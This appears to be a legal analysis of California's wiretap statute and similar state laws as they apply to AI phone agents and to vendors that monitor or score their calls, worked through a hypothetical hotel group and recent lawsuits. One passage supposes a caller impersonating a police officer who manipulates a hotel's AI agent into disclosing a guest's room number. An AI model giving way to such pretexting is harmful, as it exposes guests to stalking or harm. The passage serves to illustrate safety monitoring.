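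The decision concerns only § 632.7. Section 632 applies to conversations by telephone "or other device", so a guest who hears no notice can still sue under it even if the hotel's phones run over the internet. The law firm Loeb & Loeb welcomes the ruling, but its *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* advises companies to treat the ruling as a secondary defense and rely first on a clear recording notice that callers cannot skip.

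### What 10,000 calls could cost

Under § 637.2, a successful plaintiff can claim $5,000 per violation or three times her actual losses, whichever is greater. She doesn't have to have lost anything. Suppose that the hotel group unlawfully records 10,000 calls from California:

10,000 calls × $5,000 = $50,000,000

Galanter asks for $5,000 per call under each of two provisions. On that approach, the hotel group's total would be $100 million.

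The actual amount could be much lower. Some callers may have heard a notice, and others may have been outside California. A judge might also refuse to let 10,000 people sue together, in which case few would sue individually over a room booking.

A defendant can also argue that the total is unconstitutional, but the history of the Flanagan case isn't encouraging. The jury found that 24 calls were confidential and awarded Michael Flanagan $5,000 for each, or $120,000, plus $1.2 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the whole award to $5,000. He treated conversations on the same subject as one violation and thought a larger sum would breach the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

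The appeals court rejected both arguments and refused to limit each victim to one award, though it agreed that Flanagan could not recover punitive damages. It awarded only $10,000 because it found just two of the calls confidential under the stricter test that the Supreme Court later rejected. The Supreme Court sent the case back without considering the size of the award. Lawmakers have since added the words "per violation" to § 637.2, so a guest who phones the hotel three times has a good argument for $15,000. A court may take the constitutional objection more seriously when the total is $50 million and nobody lost money.

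Defendants facing sums of this size usually settle. The Alliance for Legal Fairness, a business group that wants to limit CIPA suits, cites an analysis of 64 health-care class actions in which class members received an average of $17.67 each and their lawyers received more than $2 million per case. If 10,000 hotel guests settled for the same average, they would receive $176,700 in total, about 0.35% of the $50 million.

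### Which state's law governs the call

A guest in Los Angeles may phone a hotel in Chicago through an agent whose servers are in Virginia. In Kearney, the California Supreme Court considered a simpler case, involving only two states. Brokers in the Atlanta office of Salomon Smith Barney had recorded calls with clients in California without telling them. Georgia law, like federal law, requires only one party's consent.

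The court rejected the brokerage's argument that federal law overrides CIPA, because Congress had intended to let states protect privacy more strictly. It then compared what each state would lose if the other's law applied. If Georgia's law applied, any company could secretly record Californians by moving its call center out of state, and California companies that had to follow CIPA would be at a competitive disadvantage. Georgia would lose very little if California's law applied, because the Atlanta brokers could keep recording as long as they told California clients at the start of the call, and their calls with everyone else would be unaffected. The court therefore applied CIPA.

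The court allowed the clients to seek an order to stop the recording but refused them damages for past calls. It said that before its ruling, a company could reasonably have thought that Georgia's law applied. A business that records Californians today would have a hard time making that argument.

The hotel group cannot avoid CIPA by putting its agent, its servers or its hotels in another state. It also can't use a guest's area code to tell where she is, because people keep their cell phone numbers when they move. The practical solution is to give every caller a notice that satisfies the strictest state's law. But Kearney is a California decision, and a court elsewhere would use its own method to choose between conflicting laws.

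### Five other states

Florida, Pennsylvania, Washington, Massachusetts and Illinois also restrict recording without everyone's consent, but their laws differ in what they prohibit and how much a caller can recover.

| State and statute | What it prohibits without everyone's consent | Minimum or fixed damages |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, Fla. Stat. §§ 934.03 and 934.10 | Intercepting a phone call or electronic message | $1,000, or $100 per day if that is more |
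| Pennsylvania, 18 Pa.C.S. §§ 5703, 5704 and 5725 | Intercepting a phone call or electronic message, with an exception for customer service calls | $1,000, or $100 per day if that is more |
| Washington, RCW 9.73.030 and 9.73.060 | Intercepting or recording a private communication | $100 per day, up to $1,000 |
| Massachusetts, G.L. c. 272, § 99 | Secretly hearing or recording a call | $1,000, or $100 per day if that is more |
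| Illinois, 720 ILCS 5/14 | Secretly recording or intercepting a private conversation or message | None, but a caller can claim actual and punitive damages |

The 10,000 calls that could cost $50 million in California would come to about $10 million at $1,000 each, assuming one call per person.

Massachusetts and Illinois prohibit only secret recording, so an open announcement should usually defeat a claim. In Washington, a business obtains consent if it tells everyone, in any reasonably effective way, that it is about to record, and the recording includes the announcement. A hotel that makes the announcement in its greeting but starts recording afterward would fail the second requirement.

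Pennsylvania's exception comes closest to allowing the oversight of AI agents. Under § 5704(15), the personnel of a business that provides customer service by phone can monitor calls with one party's consent, if the sole purpose is training, quality control or monitoring by the business. The business must normally destroy the recordings within a year. The hotel group's 90-day limit meets that deadline, and checking an agent for errors seems to count as quality control. But the exception would not cover a vendor that also uses the calls to improve its own product, and it is unclear whether an outside scoring company counts as the hotel's "personnel". Illinois has a similar exception for telemarketing and market research, which would not cover a guest who phones to book a room.

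Plaintiffs have begun to use these laws against AI vendors. On October 2, 2026, four customers of U.S. Bank sued Pegasystems in federal court in Massachusetts. Pegasystems sells Pega Voice AI, which transcribes both sides of a call in real time, suggests what the bank's employee should do next and writes a summary. The customers claim that the audio went to Pegasystems' own servers and that the company could use it to train its models. *Pegasystems class action alleges its AI secretly listened to U.S. Bank calls* (Richards, 2026) reports that they are suing under §§ 631 and 632 of CIPA and the wiretap laws of Massachusetts and Pennsylvania. They propose a separate class for each state, limited to residents who called from within it, which largely avoids the problem in Kearney.

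Another class action, involving the medical AI company Abridge, alleges that health-care providers' use of AI violates Pennsylvania's wiretap law (O'Brien, *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*, 2026). Both suits are recent and may not succeed, but they show that vendors need to consider all-party consent laws outside California too.

### SB 690 and the exemption that California dropped

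SB 690, a California bill, would have exempted most conversation monitoring from CIPA. The version the state Senate first passed protected anything done for a "commercial business purpose", a term whose definition came largely from the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's general data privacy law. The CCPA's list of business purposes includes customer service, analytics, fixing errors, and verifying or maintaining "the quality or safety of a service". Scoring an AI agent's calls for mistakes and dangerous advice fits that description almost exactly, provided the business uses no more personal information than is reasonably necessary.

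Supporters of SB 690 wanted to stop a surge of lawsuits over ordinary website technology. The Office of Senator Anna M. Caballero's *Senator Caballero's SB 690 Passed the California Legislature with bipartisan support* (2026) reports that the number of suits has grown from about 600 to nearly 4,000 since she introduced the bill in 2025. The Alliance for Legal Fairness, the bill's sponsor, described a lawyer who sued about 40 plumbing and air-conditioning companies around Sacramento on behalf of another lawyer who had never been their customer. The Alliance also argued that the CCPA already governs how companies use data online. That law lets people opt out of some uses instead of requiring their consent beforehand, partly because lawmakers expected people to click through repeated consent requests without reading them.

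Opponents replied that people can't opt out of surveillance they don't know about. Individuals can't sue for most violations of the CCPA, so the exemption would have left enforcement largely to state officials. A coalition of privacy and civil rights groups warned that companies could spy on people just to train AI. In *How Silicon Valley used Main Street's outrage against California privacy law* (2026), Ortiz reports that Meta, Amazon, Google and X backed the bill, although its public face was small businesses such as a solar installer facing a claim for more than $35,000.

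The sponsor's evidence was mainly about website trackers that collect information such as internet addresses, which does little to justify an exemption for secretly recording phone calls. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made much the same objection, noting that the exemption was not limited to websites and could have covered any recording with a commercial purpose. Caballero agreed to remove the exemption, and the bill was amended in early July 2026. National Law Review's *SENATE BILL 690 AMENDED* (2026) lists the deleted provisions, including the exemptions from §§ 631, 632 and 632.7.

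Governor Gavin Newsom signed the much narrower version on September 30, 2026. It concerns only § 638.51, which restricts pen registers (devices or software that record whom a person contacts but not what they say). GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026) has the final text. Starting January 1, 2027, only the state's attorney general can sue a private company under § 637.2 for using a pen register on a website or app. The change also applies to pending claims in suits filed in the two years before that date. WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) emphasizes that the conduct remains illegal, so companies still need to be careful.

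SB 690 does almost nothing for the hotel group, because recording or transcribing what a guest said exposes the group to claims under §§ 631 and 632, which lawmakers did not change. The new law may encourage more of these claims. Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026), in *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*, report that plaintiffs' lawyers are already moving to § 631 and the federal Wiretap Act. When Newsom signed the bill, he warned that litigants could also abuse other old parts of CIPA and asked lawmakers to revisit them. Pan and her colleagues think he meant § 631, which the legislature considered changing in 2025 before that effort stalled.

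## When a monitoring vendor counts as an eavesdropper

Plaintiffs who sue AI vendors in California rely heavily on § 631 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), which prohibits reading a communication in transit without everyone's consent. The prohibition doesn't apply to participants, so a hotel group, for example, doesn't violate it by listening to calls on its own phone line. A vendor that scores those calls could violate it if a court regards the vendor as an outsider rather than as part of the hotel group's side of the call. The hotel group could then be liable too, because § 631 also prohibits helping an eavesdropper.

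Federal trial judges disagree about how to classify vendors. Their two main tests both go back to a pair of old California cases, one about a tape recorder and the other about an extension phone.

### A tape recorder and an extension phone

Robert Ulrich, an employee of the city of San Jose, taped a phone call with Harold Rogers and let other people hear parts of it. Rogers sued him and the city. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), the California Court of Appeal held that Rogers had no claim under § 631, because "only a third party can listen secretly to a private conversation." Rogers knew that Ulrich was listening, even though he didn't know about the tape.

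The Court of Appeal called § 631 "quite ambiguous" in *Warden v. Kahn* (1979) but kept to this reading, and courts still follow it. In June 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim that Papa John's had eavesdropped on a visitor to its website, because a company can't eavesdrop on its own conversation (Bloomberg Law, *Papa John's Takes Ninth Circuit Win in 'Session Replay' Lawsuit*, 2025). The rule applies only to § 631, so participants can still violate § 632 by recording a confidential call, as the Court of Appeal explained in *Forest E. Olson, Inc. v. Superior Court* (1976).

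In Ribas v. Clark (1985), a woman asked someone to listen on an extension phone while she talked to her ex-husband, who then sued the listener. The listener argued that § 631 protects communications only while they are in transit, and that this one had already arrived. The Supreme Court of California held that the ex-husband's complaint nevertheless described a violation. It distinguished repeating a conversation afterward from letting an unannounced second listener hear it live, a distinction Justice Kennard later used in the Flanagan case.

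A scoring vendor partly resembles both the recorder and the listener. It provides equipment that a participant chose to use, as Ulrich chose his tape recorder. But it is also a separate company that hears the call live, at a participant's request and without the other side's knowledge.

### The extension test and the capability test

Under the extension test, a vendor is its client's tool unless it uses the conversation for its own purposes. The leading example is *Graham v. Noom* (2021), which Judge Susan Illston describes in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Noom's website used software from FullStory to replay visitors' keystrokes, clicks and scrolling. FullStory kept the recordings on its own servers, but the plaintiffs didn't allege that it used them for its own purposes. The court in *Graham*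 compared the software to Ulrich's tape recorder and treated FullStory as an extension of Noom.

The wording of § 631 gives this test some support. The section prohibits reading a message or trying to learn its contents, and a company that only holds data for a client arguably does neither. In Williams v. What If Holdings (2022), a judge ruled for the defendant because nobody alleged that the software provider engaged with the data "in any way other than to store it." It also seems odd to punish a business for buying a service that it could perform itself, since Ulrich would hardly have become an eavesdropper by renting his tape recorder.

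Under the capability test, a vendor is a third party if it is able to use the conversation for its own purposes, whether or not it does. This test comes from Javier v. Assurance IQ (2023), a case about software much like FullStory's. The judge pointed out that § 631 prohibits reading a message in transit and separately prohibits using what was learned that way. If reading a message were unlawful only when the vendor used the contents for itself, the separate ban on use would be almost redundant.

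A defender of the extension test could reply that the ban on use would still apply to people who exploit information from someone else's wiretap. This reply is weaker against Illston, because she describes the ban as covering a company that eavesdrops and then uses what it heard.

The Javier judge also relied on Ribas, where the court never considered what the listener meant to do with the conversation. This argument is harder to answer because the listener in Ribas was on the line only at a participant's request, which is how vendors describe their own role, and that request was no defense.

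Read literally, though, Ribas would make any outside company that hears a call an eavesdropper, even one that only stores it. Some judges come close to accepting this. In Saleh v. Nike, the court focused on whether the vendor was a separate legal entity. Illston finds that approach less helpful.

The capability test still requires a plaintiff to allege facts that show the capability. In Yockey v. Salesforce, a suit about chat software that Kaiser used with its customers, the judge adopted the test in 2023 but found the complaint inadequate because it didn't show that Salesforce could do anything with the chats except pass them to Kaiser. The plaintiffs added details of how Salesforce used chats to train AI models and improve its products, and in 2024 the judge accepted that Salesforce was a third party.

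### Google and the telephone-company exemption

The main rulings on AI call software were all on motions to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers whether they would plausibly amount to a violation. None of these rulings is a finding that a vendor broke the law. The plaintiffs still had to prove their allegations, as the plaintiff in Gutierrez v. Converse failed to do.

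Misael Ambriz brought the earliest of the leading cases in October 2023, alleging that Google had wiretapped his call to Verizon's customer service. Verizon used Google's Cloud Contact Center AI, whose virtual agent speaks to callers. When a human employee takes over, the software transcribes the call live and suggests replies.

In *Ambriz v. Google, LLC* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California dismissed the suit without applying either test. Section 631 exempts telephone companies and their agents when they monitor calls to operate the company's services. Ambriz's lawyer conceded that Verizon was a telephone company. In the complaint, Ambriz described Google as representing Verizon to its customers and providing the features Verizon wanted, which made Google Verizon's agent. Ambriz argued that the exemption should cover only wiretapping necessary to the service, but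 Lin found no such limit in the text.

Lin doubted that Ambriz could fix the complaint but let him try. According to the law firm Goodwin, other plaintiffs joined him, and the new complaint covered calls to companies outside the telephone business, including a large home improvement chain. MediaPost's *Google Must Face Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant* names Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot among the businesses that used the software. On February 10, 2025, Lin allowed the case to proceed.

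Google argued that it trained its models on a client's calls only with the client's permission, and that the plaintiffs had not alleged any such training. This would have been a strong defense under the extension test, but Lin chose the capability test, for much the same textual reason as the judge in Javier. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) explains that Google's terms allowed it to use call data for its own purposes if the client agreed, which was enough for Lin to infer the capability.

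She also rejected Google's argument that its software had done the listening and that software is not a "person" under § 631. Google is a corporation, which the law treats as a person, and it had acted through its technology. She found it irrelevant that the callers might have used cell phones. To show that Google had read the calls in transit, the plaintiffs alleged that it transcribed them and worked out what callers wanted while they were still talking.

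Lin's two rulings are compatible, although she treated Google as Verizon's agent in one and as a possible eavesdropper in the other. The exemption covers a vendor acting for a telephone company, but working for any other business doesn't by itself make a vendor part of the conversation. The hotel group is not a telephone company, so its scoring vendor falls outside the exemption and could count as an eavesdropper.

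Ambriz is also the strictest of the leading rulings on AI call software. In the later cases, the defendants allegedly did use conversations for their own benefit, so the plaintiffs had a good chance of succeeding under either test.

### An AI agent that takes pizza orders

Taylor v. ConverseNow concerns an AI agent itself, not separate software that monitors one. Eliza Taylor called a Domino's in Delano, California. An automated voice thanked her for calling Domino's, and she gave her name, address and credit card number. She says she didn't know the call had gone to ConverseNow, whose AI agents answer phones for more than a thousand stores in 43 states. According to the complaint, the agents introduce themselves by name as employees of the store.

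ConverseNow argued that it was an extension of Domino's. Illston disagreed in August 2025, largely because of what the company had published about itself. On its website, ConverseNow described a "self-learning system" that improved with millions of calls a month and benefited "new and existing partners alike." Its privacy policy listed improving its products and advertisements among the uses of the data. Live staff also stepped in on complex orders, and the system learned from how they handled them. Illston adopted the capability test, but she also contrasted ConverseNow with FullStory, which was not alleged to have used its client's data.

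ConverseNow's other argument sounds more persuasive. It claimed to be a party to the call because Domino's had routed the call to ConverseNow's servers and ConverseNow's agent was the one talking to Taylor. Illston rejected this because callers believe they are talking to Domino's. In Lisota, Judge Jenkins was instead willing to treat Heartland as a party to any call it had answered. Since Illston's reasoning depends on what the caller believes, a hotel group could weaken this kind of claim by having its agent name the company that runs the agent.

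The two judges also drew opposite conclusions from similar advertising. RingCentral's marketing helped it under federal law because it showed that listening was part of the service, while ConverseNow's hurt it under California law because it showed that the company could benefit from the calls. Both judges may be right, since the statutes differ, but a vendor can't safely use the same product description for both.

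Illston found support in a 2024 case about Amazon Connect, a call-center service that now includes automatic evaluation of AI agents. In Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services, a Capital One customer alleged that Amazon recorded and analyzed her call. Amazon's terms let it use such calls to develop its AI. A federal judge in Washington State found the allegations sufficient and noted the lack of evidence that Amazon Connect was "incapable of using the data for any other purpose." That wording comes close to requiring the vendor to prove it couldn't use the calls. Amazon may therefore qualify for the federal exception for communication providers and still face a claim in California.

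Illston also let Taylor's § 632 claim proceed. She called ConverseNow's remark that nobody has a privacy interest in "pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms" flippant, and held that the personal and financial details Taylor relied on were enough at the pleading stage. People usually give the same details when they book a hotel room by phone.

Privacy World's *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) warns businesses that they could be liable for aiding a vendor like ConverseNow, although Taylor sued only ConverseNow.

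### Invoca's call analytics

Invoca's product is the closest of these to the hotel group's scoring system. It records calls to a client, analyzes them with AI, and returns dashboards, reports and searchable transcripts. According to Farley and Saladrigas, the software monitors calls for particular phrases and the caller's mood.

In Valencia v. Invoca, AT&T customers alleged that Invoca recorded and analyzed their calls without consent. Invoca argued that it was only an extension of AT&T. On November 17, 2025, Judge Hernán Vera of the federal court for the Central District of California denied Invoca's motion to dismiss (Bloomberg Law's *AT&T Subscribers Advance Invoca Suit Over Recorded Client Calls* (2025)). Vera adopted the capability test, but the plaintiffs also alleged that Invoca actually used the calls for its own purposes.

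Invoca had already lost a similar motion in March 2025 in *Busby v. Invoca, Inc.*, a suit about calls to the television companies DISH and DirecTV. Judge James Donato of the Northern District of California found it plausible that Invoca was an eavesdropper because it was a separate company, took no part in the calls, and claimed the right to use data from them to "market" and "enhance" its own services. He distinguished *Rogers* because DISH and DirecTV had not recorded their own conversations.

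Donato's ruling on recording notices matters just as much. DISH callers had heard that the company would monitor and record calls for "quality assurance or training purposes," and DirecTV callers had heard a similar notice. Donato held that hearing these notices did not amount to consent for Invoca to record the calls. He also let the § 632 claim proceed, on the theory that callers expected the conversation to stay between themselves and the companies they had phoned.

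This should encourage Judy Galanter, who accepts that she heard a quality notice before Cresta's software allegedly analyzed her call. However, Donato's reasoning on § 632 is open to challenge because a call that follows a recording notice is probably not confidential under the Flanagan test. Donato did not discuss Flanagan and relied instead on the statute's language about a desire to confine the conversation to its parties.

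The ruling makes a generic quality notice a poor defense for the hotel group if its vendor has interests of its own. It gives less guidance on a vendor that only checks the agent's answers, because Donato relied partly on Invoca's alleged right to reuse the data.

### In re Otter.AI

Otter's AI assistant joins calls on Zoom, Microsoft Teams or Google Meet, then records and transcribes them. The plaintiffs in four combined suits from 2025 allege that it did this without everyone's consent and that Otter trained its AI on the results. Somebody else's assistant recorded the lead plaintiff, Justin Brewer, who never had an Otter account. Otter's privacy policy left customers to get permission from "co-workers, friends or other third parties," according to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026).

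Otter argued that it works at the direction of the account holder or meeting host. On August 13, 2026, Judge Eumi Lee of the Northern District of California let the main wiretap claims proceed. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), she thought the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept and used conversations for its own commercial purposes, including developing AI models. The plaintiffs could therefore argue that Otter was an eavesdropper, not just the host's service provider.

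Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) overstates the ruling by describing it as a finding that Otter had acted as an eavesdropper. Lee had only the complaint in front of her and made no findings about what Otter did. Dinzeo's *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law* (August 2026) describes the case as still at an early stage, but says the ruling might influence similar claims over ChatGPT and Grok.

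The federal claim also survived, which is more surprising because the account holder had consented, so the plaintiffs needed the crime-tort exception. Lee found it plausible that Otter intercepted the calls for a tortious purpose, according to *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, an article by O'Connell, a consultant to wealth managers. The ruling should help Tarra Chamberlain, who is making a similar argument against Granola in the same federal district, although it doesn't bind other judges there.

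Lee was stricter about confidentiality. She required the plaintiffs to describe the substance of their conversations, not just label them "private" or "sensitive." Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that several plaintiffs failed to show a reasonable expectation of privacy. O'Connell adds that the invasion-of-privacy claims survived only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider. The core CIPA claim survived for every California plaintiff.

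Lee's requirement of detail is hard to reconcile with Flanagan, where a call could be confidential despite its mundane content. Still, a guest suing the hotel group under § 632 would be wise to describe what she told the agent. Taylor suggests that giving a credit card number would be enough.

MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that Judge Lee dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims, with permission to amend, but let the Illinois voiceprint claim continue.

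### Privacy policies as evidence

Plaintiffs can't inspect a vendor's servers before they sue, so they quote what the vendor has published, as in Thompson v. SoundHound AI, a newer suit in a California state court. The plaintiff phoned a Chipotle restaurant, and SoundHound's voice agent answered. She had heard that the call "will be recorded," but she says she wasn't told that an outside AI company would receive the conversation and use it for its own purposes.

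To show that SoundHound had purposes of its own and was more than Chipotle's tool, the plaintiff quotes SoundHound's privacy policy. According to the policy, the company uses data from conversations to improve its services and shares some information with its data partners. Bleicher and Landis call this using the policy "offensively." The policy does little for SoundHound's defense, since a person ordering lunch by phone has no reason to look for it.

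A vendor's marketing can also attract lawsuits. Farley and Saladrigas report that plaintiffs' lawyers search vendors' websites for language about model training and use published customer lists to find companies to sue. A hotel group that lets its scoring vendor display the hotel's logo may be making itself a target for such a suit.

Making the privacy policy match the contract would be safer for a vendor than publishing less, which would leave callers even less informed and wouldn't change what the vendor does with their calls. Suppose the hotel group's contract forbids all reuse, but the vendor still states in its general privacy policy that it will learn from every conversation. A guest who has never seen the contract will quote the policy, and the judge may accept her account until the court considers the evidence.

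### Three versions of the hotel group's scoring vendor

Whether a vendor counts as an eavesdropper depends on what it may do with the calls. The table gives the likely results under § 631 if the vendor listens live and the greeting doesn't mention it. These results are predictions from commercial cases, because the rulings above don't address monitoring for AI safety.

| What the vendor may do | Extension test | Capability test |
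|---|---|---|
| Score the hotel group's calls and nothing else | Probably the hotel's tool | Uncertain |
| Also train its own models on the calls | Third party once it does so | Third party even if it never does so |
| Also pool safety incidents from all its clients | Probably a third party, but arguable | Almost certainly a third party |

A vendor that only scores calls looks much like FullStory. It analyzes what people said, which a tape recorder can't do, but only for the hotel group. It could still count as an eavesdropper under the capability test, because judges haven't clearly separated what a vendor can technically do from what its contract permits. In Ambriz, Google needed each client's permission to train on calls, and Judge Lin still found it plausible that Google had the capability.

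The hotel group can point out that its contract flatly prohibits what Google's terms let the client switch on. It can also cite the 2023 ruling in Yockey, where the complaint failed because it did not show that Salesforce could use the chats for any other purpose. A plaintiff could reply that companies can rewrite their contracts and that the vendor still has the audio. The law firm Wilson Sonsini suggests that companies either disable training on calls and prohibit it by contract, or announce that a third party operates the AI agent. It warns that some courts may require both. Technical limits would help most, because they would strengthen the argument that the vendor cannot retain or reuse the audio.

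If the vendor is allowed to train its own models on the calls, the hotel group has little left to argue under the capability test. Taylor, Valencia and Busby all went against vendors that allegedly improved their own products this way. Under the extension test, a vendor with permission to train still counts as a tool until it uses that permission. That could help a vendor that never did, but few vendors would negotiate for data they didn't want. If the vendor did train on the calls, it would also risk liability under the separate ban on using what an eavesdropper learns.

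The hardest case is a vendor that uses what it learns from one client's calls to monitor calls for its other clients. Suppose a caller pretending to be a police officer persuades one hotel's AI phone agent to reveal a guest's room number. The vendor that scores the hotel's calls studies this one and adds a check for the same trick to the system it runs for all its clients. A week later, the check catches a similar caller at another hotel group. Serious failures may be rare at any one hotel, so a vendor that could learn only from each client's own calls would catch fewer of them.

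The hotel group could argue that it hired the vendor partly for what the vendor learns elsewhere, so pooling is part of the service rather than a separate purpose. A sympathetic judge might agree under the extension test. Pooling for safety also seems less self-interested than building a new product or selling advertisements.

But the vendor also gains from it, because every incident makes its product better and easier to sell. The vendor uses the words of a guest who phoned one hotel to protect businesses she never called. ConverseNow boasted of helping "new and existing partners alike," which is almost the same arrangement, and Illston counted it against the company.

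A good motive probably wouldn't help the vendor either. In Smith v. YETI Coolers (2024), which Illston cites on confidentiality, a payment processor allegedly took customers' personal and financial information and used it in a fraud prevention tool. Preventing fraud also protects customers, yet the judge found it plausible that the information was confidential. Motive matters even less under the capability test, which treats a vendor as a third party if it is able to use the call for its own purposes.

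The distinction in Ribas suggests a way to keep some of the benefit of pooling. The vendor could score the hotel group's calls under a contract that forbids any other use. When it flags a serious incident, the hotel's staff could write a short description without the caller's words or identity and share it with the vendor and its other clients. The hotel group would then be repeating part of its own conversation afterward, which § 631 treats very differently from letting an outsider listen live. The vendor would still have to satisfy the capability test when it scored the call, but the pooling would no longer be evidence against it. This method is slower and would miss patterns that appear only when someone compares calls from many hotels.

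## What a plaintiff must prove to win

A guest who convinces a judge that the hotel group's scoring vendor may be an eavesdropper has only survived a motion to dismiss. She still has to produce evidence, and the judge can end the case without a trial, at summary judgment, if the evidence leaves no real factual dispute for a jury to decide. In federal court she must also show a concrete injury. Unless she can sue on behalf of other callers, she stands to win a few thousand dollars, and the suit may cost far more than that to bring.

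As of December 2026, no court appears to have granted summary judgment or certified a class in a wiretap suit against an AI call vendor. Ambriz v. Google dates from 2023, but in August 2026 the plaintiffs were still opposing a motion to dismiss their amended claims, according to MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026). In May 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, upheld Amazon's victory in a suit over its processing of calls to the financial company John Hancock. But those claims were about biometric data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Defeats Biometric Suit Over John Hancock Customer Calls* (2026). Most of the guidance on wiretap claims therefore comes from suits over websites.

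### A concrete injury

Lawmakers can let people sue over a harmless act, but they can't make that act count as the concrete injury that federal courts require. The Ninth Circuit applied this rule to Pennsylvania's wiretap law in *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025). Ashley Popa sued after browsing a pet-supply website that used Microsoft's Clarity software to record visitors' clicks, mouse movements and typing so that the shop could replay each visit.

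Judge Jed Rakoff, writing for the court, found that Clarity had collected at most Popa's pet-store preferences and the name of her street. He compared the software to a clerk who watches shoppers to see which aisles are popular. Popa argued that any violation of a privacy statute was a sufficient injury. Rakoff answered that the common law had never recognized a general right to privacy, only four specific torts, and that Popa's experience didn't resemble any of them. According to MediaPost's *Microsoft Prevails In Privacy Battle Over 'Session Replay'*, the Third Circuit reached the same result in a suit against GameStop over the same software.

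Trial judges have to decide how private information must be before a plaintiff can sue over it. In February 2026, a federal judge in Southern California held that a man's searches on a health website did not give him standing because they weren't tied to his own medical history (Inside Class Actions' *Sensitive Search Terms Not Enough to Establish Article III Standing Under Popa* (2026)). Judge Vince Chhabria was more generous to a woman who had visited an eating-disorder clinic's website. He thought shopping for a football jersey might be too trivial to support a suit, but looking for eating-disorder treatment was not.

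Thele v. Google applied the requirement to an AI system. Two users alleged that Google had switched on its Gemini model by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, where it could have gathered financial, medical and other details from their messages. Judge Noel Wise dismissed the suit in July 2026. The lawyer Vivian Wen explains that the plaintiffs had described what Gemini could access but not what it had accessed or used. They also could not seek an order against future tracking, because they could turn the feature off. Wise noted that they had seen no targeted advertisements or other signs that Gemini had used their data, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint, Bleicher and Landis report.

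A guest who phones the hotel group is in a better position than either Popa or the Gemini users. Like Lisota, she can compare secret listening to intrusion upon seclusion, one of Rakoff's four torts. Rakoff also distinguished Jones v. Ford, in which the Ninth Circuit had accepted that drivers could sue over cars that copied and permanently stored their text messages and call logs. Recording a guest's own words is at least as intrusive. Unlike the Gemini users, the guest also can't turn the monitoring off.

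She could still lose on this point, because Rakoff looked for "embarrassing, invasive, or otherwise private information" and a judge might find none in a request for a double room. A guest who read out her credit card number or explained why she needed a wheelchair-accessible bathroom would have a stronger claim. The counterargument is that the tort concerns the intrusion, so it shouldn't matter whether the eavesdropper heard anything private. The Ninth Circuit has not yet decided this question for recorded business calls.

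In *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, Aiello argues that Popa may defeat suits that rely on the capability test, because a vendor's ability to misuse a call is not an injury. This is too pessimistic for plaintiffs whose calls a vendor actually transcribed. In Ambriz, the court used capability to decide whether Google was an outsider, but the alleged injury was that Google had listened. Aiello's argument is stronger against a plaintiff whose only complaint is that a vendor might train a model on her call. Aiello also accepts that courts may treat phone calls differently from website tracking.

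Plaintiffs must eventually support their claim of injury with evidence. In a suit against the retailer Rack Room Shoes, a federal judge let wiretap claims proceed in 2025, then dismissed them for lack of standing in September 2026. The plaintiffs had shown that the store's website used Meta's tracking tools, but they had no reliable evidence that the tools had intercepted their own communications (Kiefer, Landis and Thomassen, 2026, *CIPA Tracking Cases Hit Class Certification*). A caller would have less trouble producing such evidence, because the hotel group's files contain a recording of her voice and the vendor's score.

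Some plaintiffs avoid the issue by suing in state court, where standing rules can be looser. Bleicher and Landis think this is probably why the plaintiff in Thompson v. SoundHound brought only state-law claims. Moving such a case to federal court may backfire on the company, because the party that wants a federal court to hear a case must show that the plaintiff has standing. The company would have to argue that the caller suffered a real injury, and then deny that it did anything wrong.

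### Proof that someone read the communication in transit

Section 631 normally requires proof that an outsider read a communication in transit or tried to. The Ninth Circuit's *Gutierrez v. Converse Inc* (2025) shows how difficult that can be to prove. Nora Gutierrez used a chat feature that ran on Salesforce software on the shoe company Converse's website, and she sued Converse for helping Salesforce eavesdrop.

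The plaintiff's evidence consisted mainly of the encryption that Salesforce added to each message and a spreadsheet that allegedly showed logins from Salesforce accounts. Converse's expert testified that a password protected the chats and that Salesforce might see them only if Converse asked for technical help. The messages also traveled in separate packets that were unintelligible until Converse received them, according to Mayer Brown's *CIPA Claims Stumble at Summary Judgment* (2025). The Ninth Circuit ruled for Converse in July 2025 because the evidence showed, at best, that Salesforce "could read" the messages. A vendor's ability to read messages may therefore help a case survive a motion to dismiss, but it doesn't prove that the vendor read them. The decision is not binding precedent.

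Judge Jay Bybee wrote separately about § 631's ban on tapping telephone lines. He would not apply it to the internet, because legislators in 1967 were thinking of telephones with wires at both ends. He suggested that plaintiffs are stretching CIPA to cover websites because it offers $5,000 per violation, while California's newer consumer privacy law offers $750. His reasoning is less helpful to a company that monitors phone calls, because he thinks the law was meant for them. A hotel group whose AI agent answers over the internet could still try his argument, much as Papa John's did under § 632.7 in Guerra.

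Chhabria's ruling in *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center LLC* (2025) examines in more detail what "reading" and "in transit" mean. The clinic had promised visitors that their communications were "100% confidential", but its website used a Meta tool that reported which pages they opened. Jane Doe, who had anorexia, saw advertisements for the clinic on Facebook the day she first visited its site. Chhabria accepted that Meta had obtained the contents of her communications. But the data went to Meta about 0.2 seconds after it went to the clinic, and Meta could not use the encrypted packets until it had reassembled them, by which time Doe's communication had already reached the clinic.

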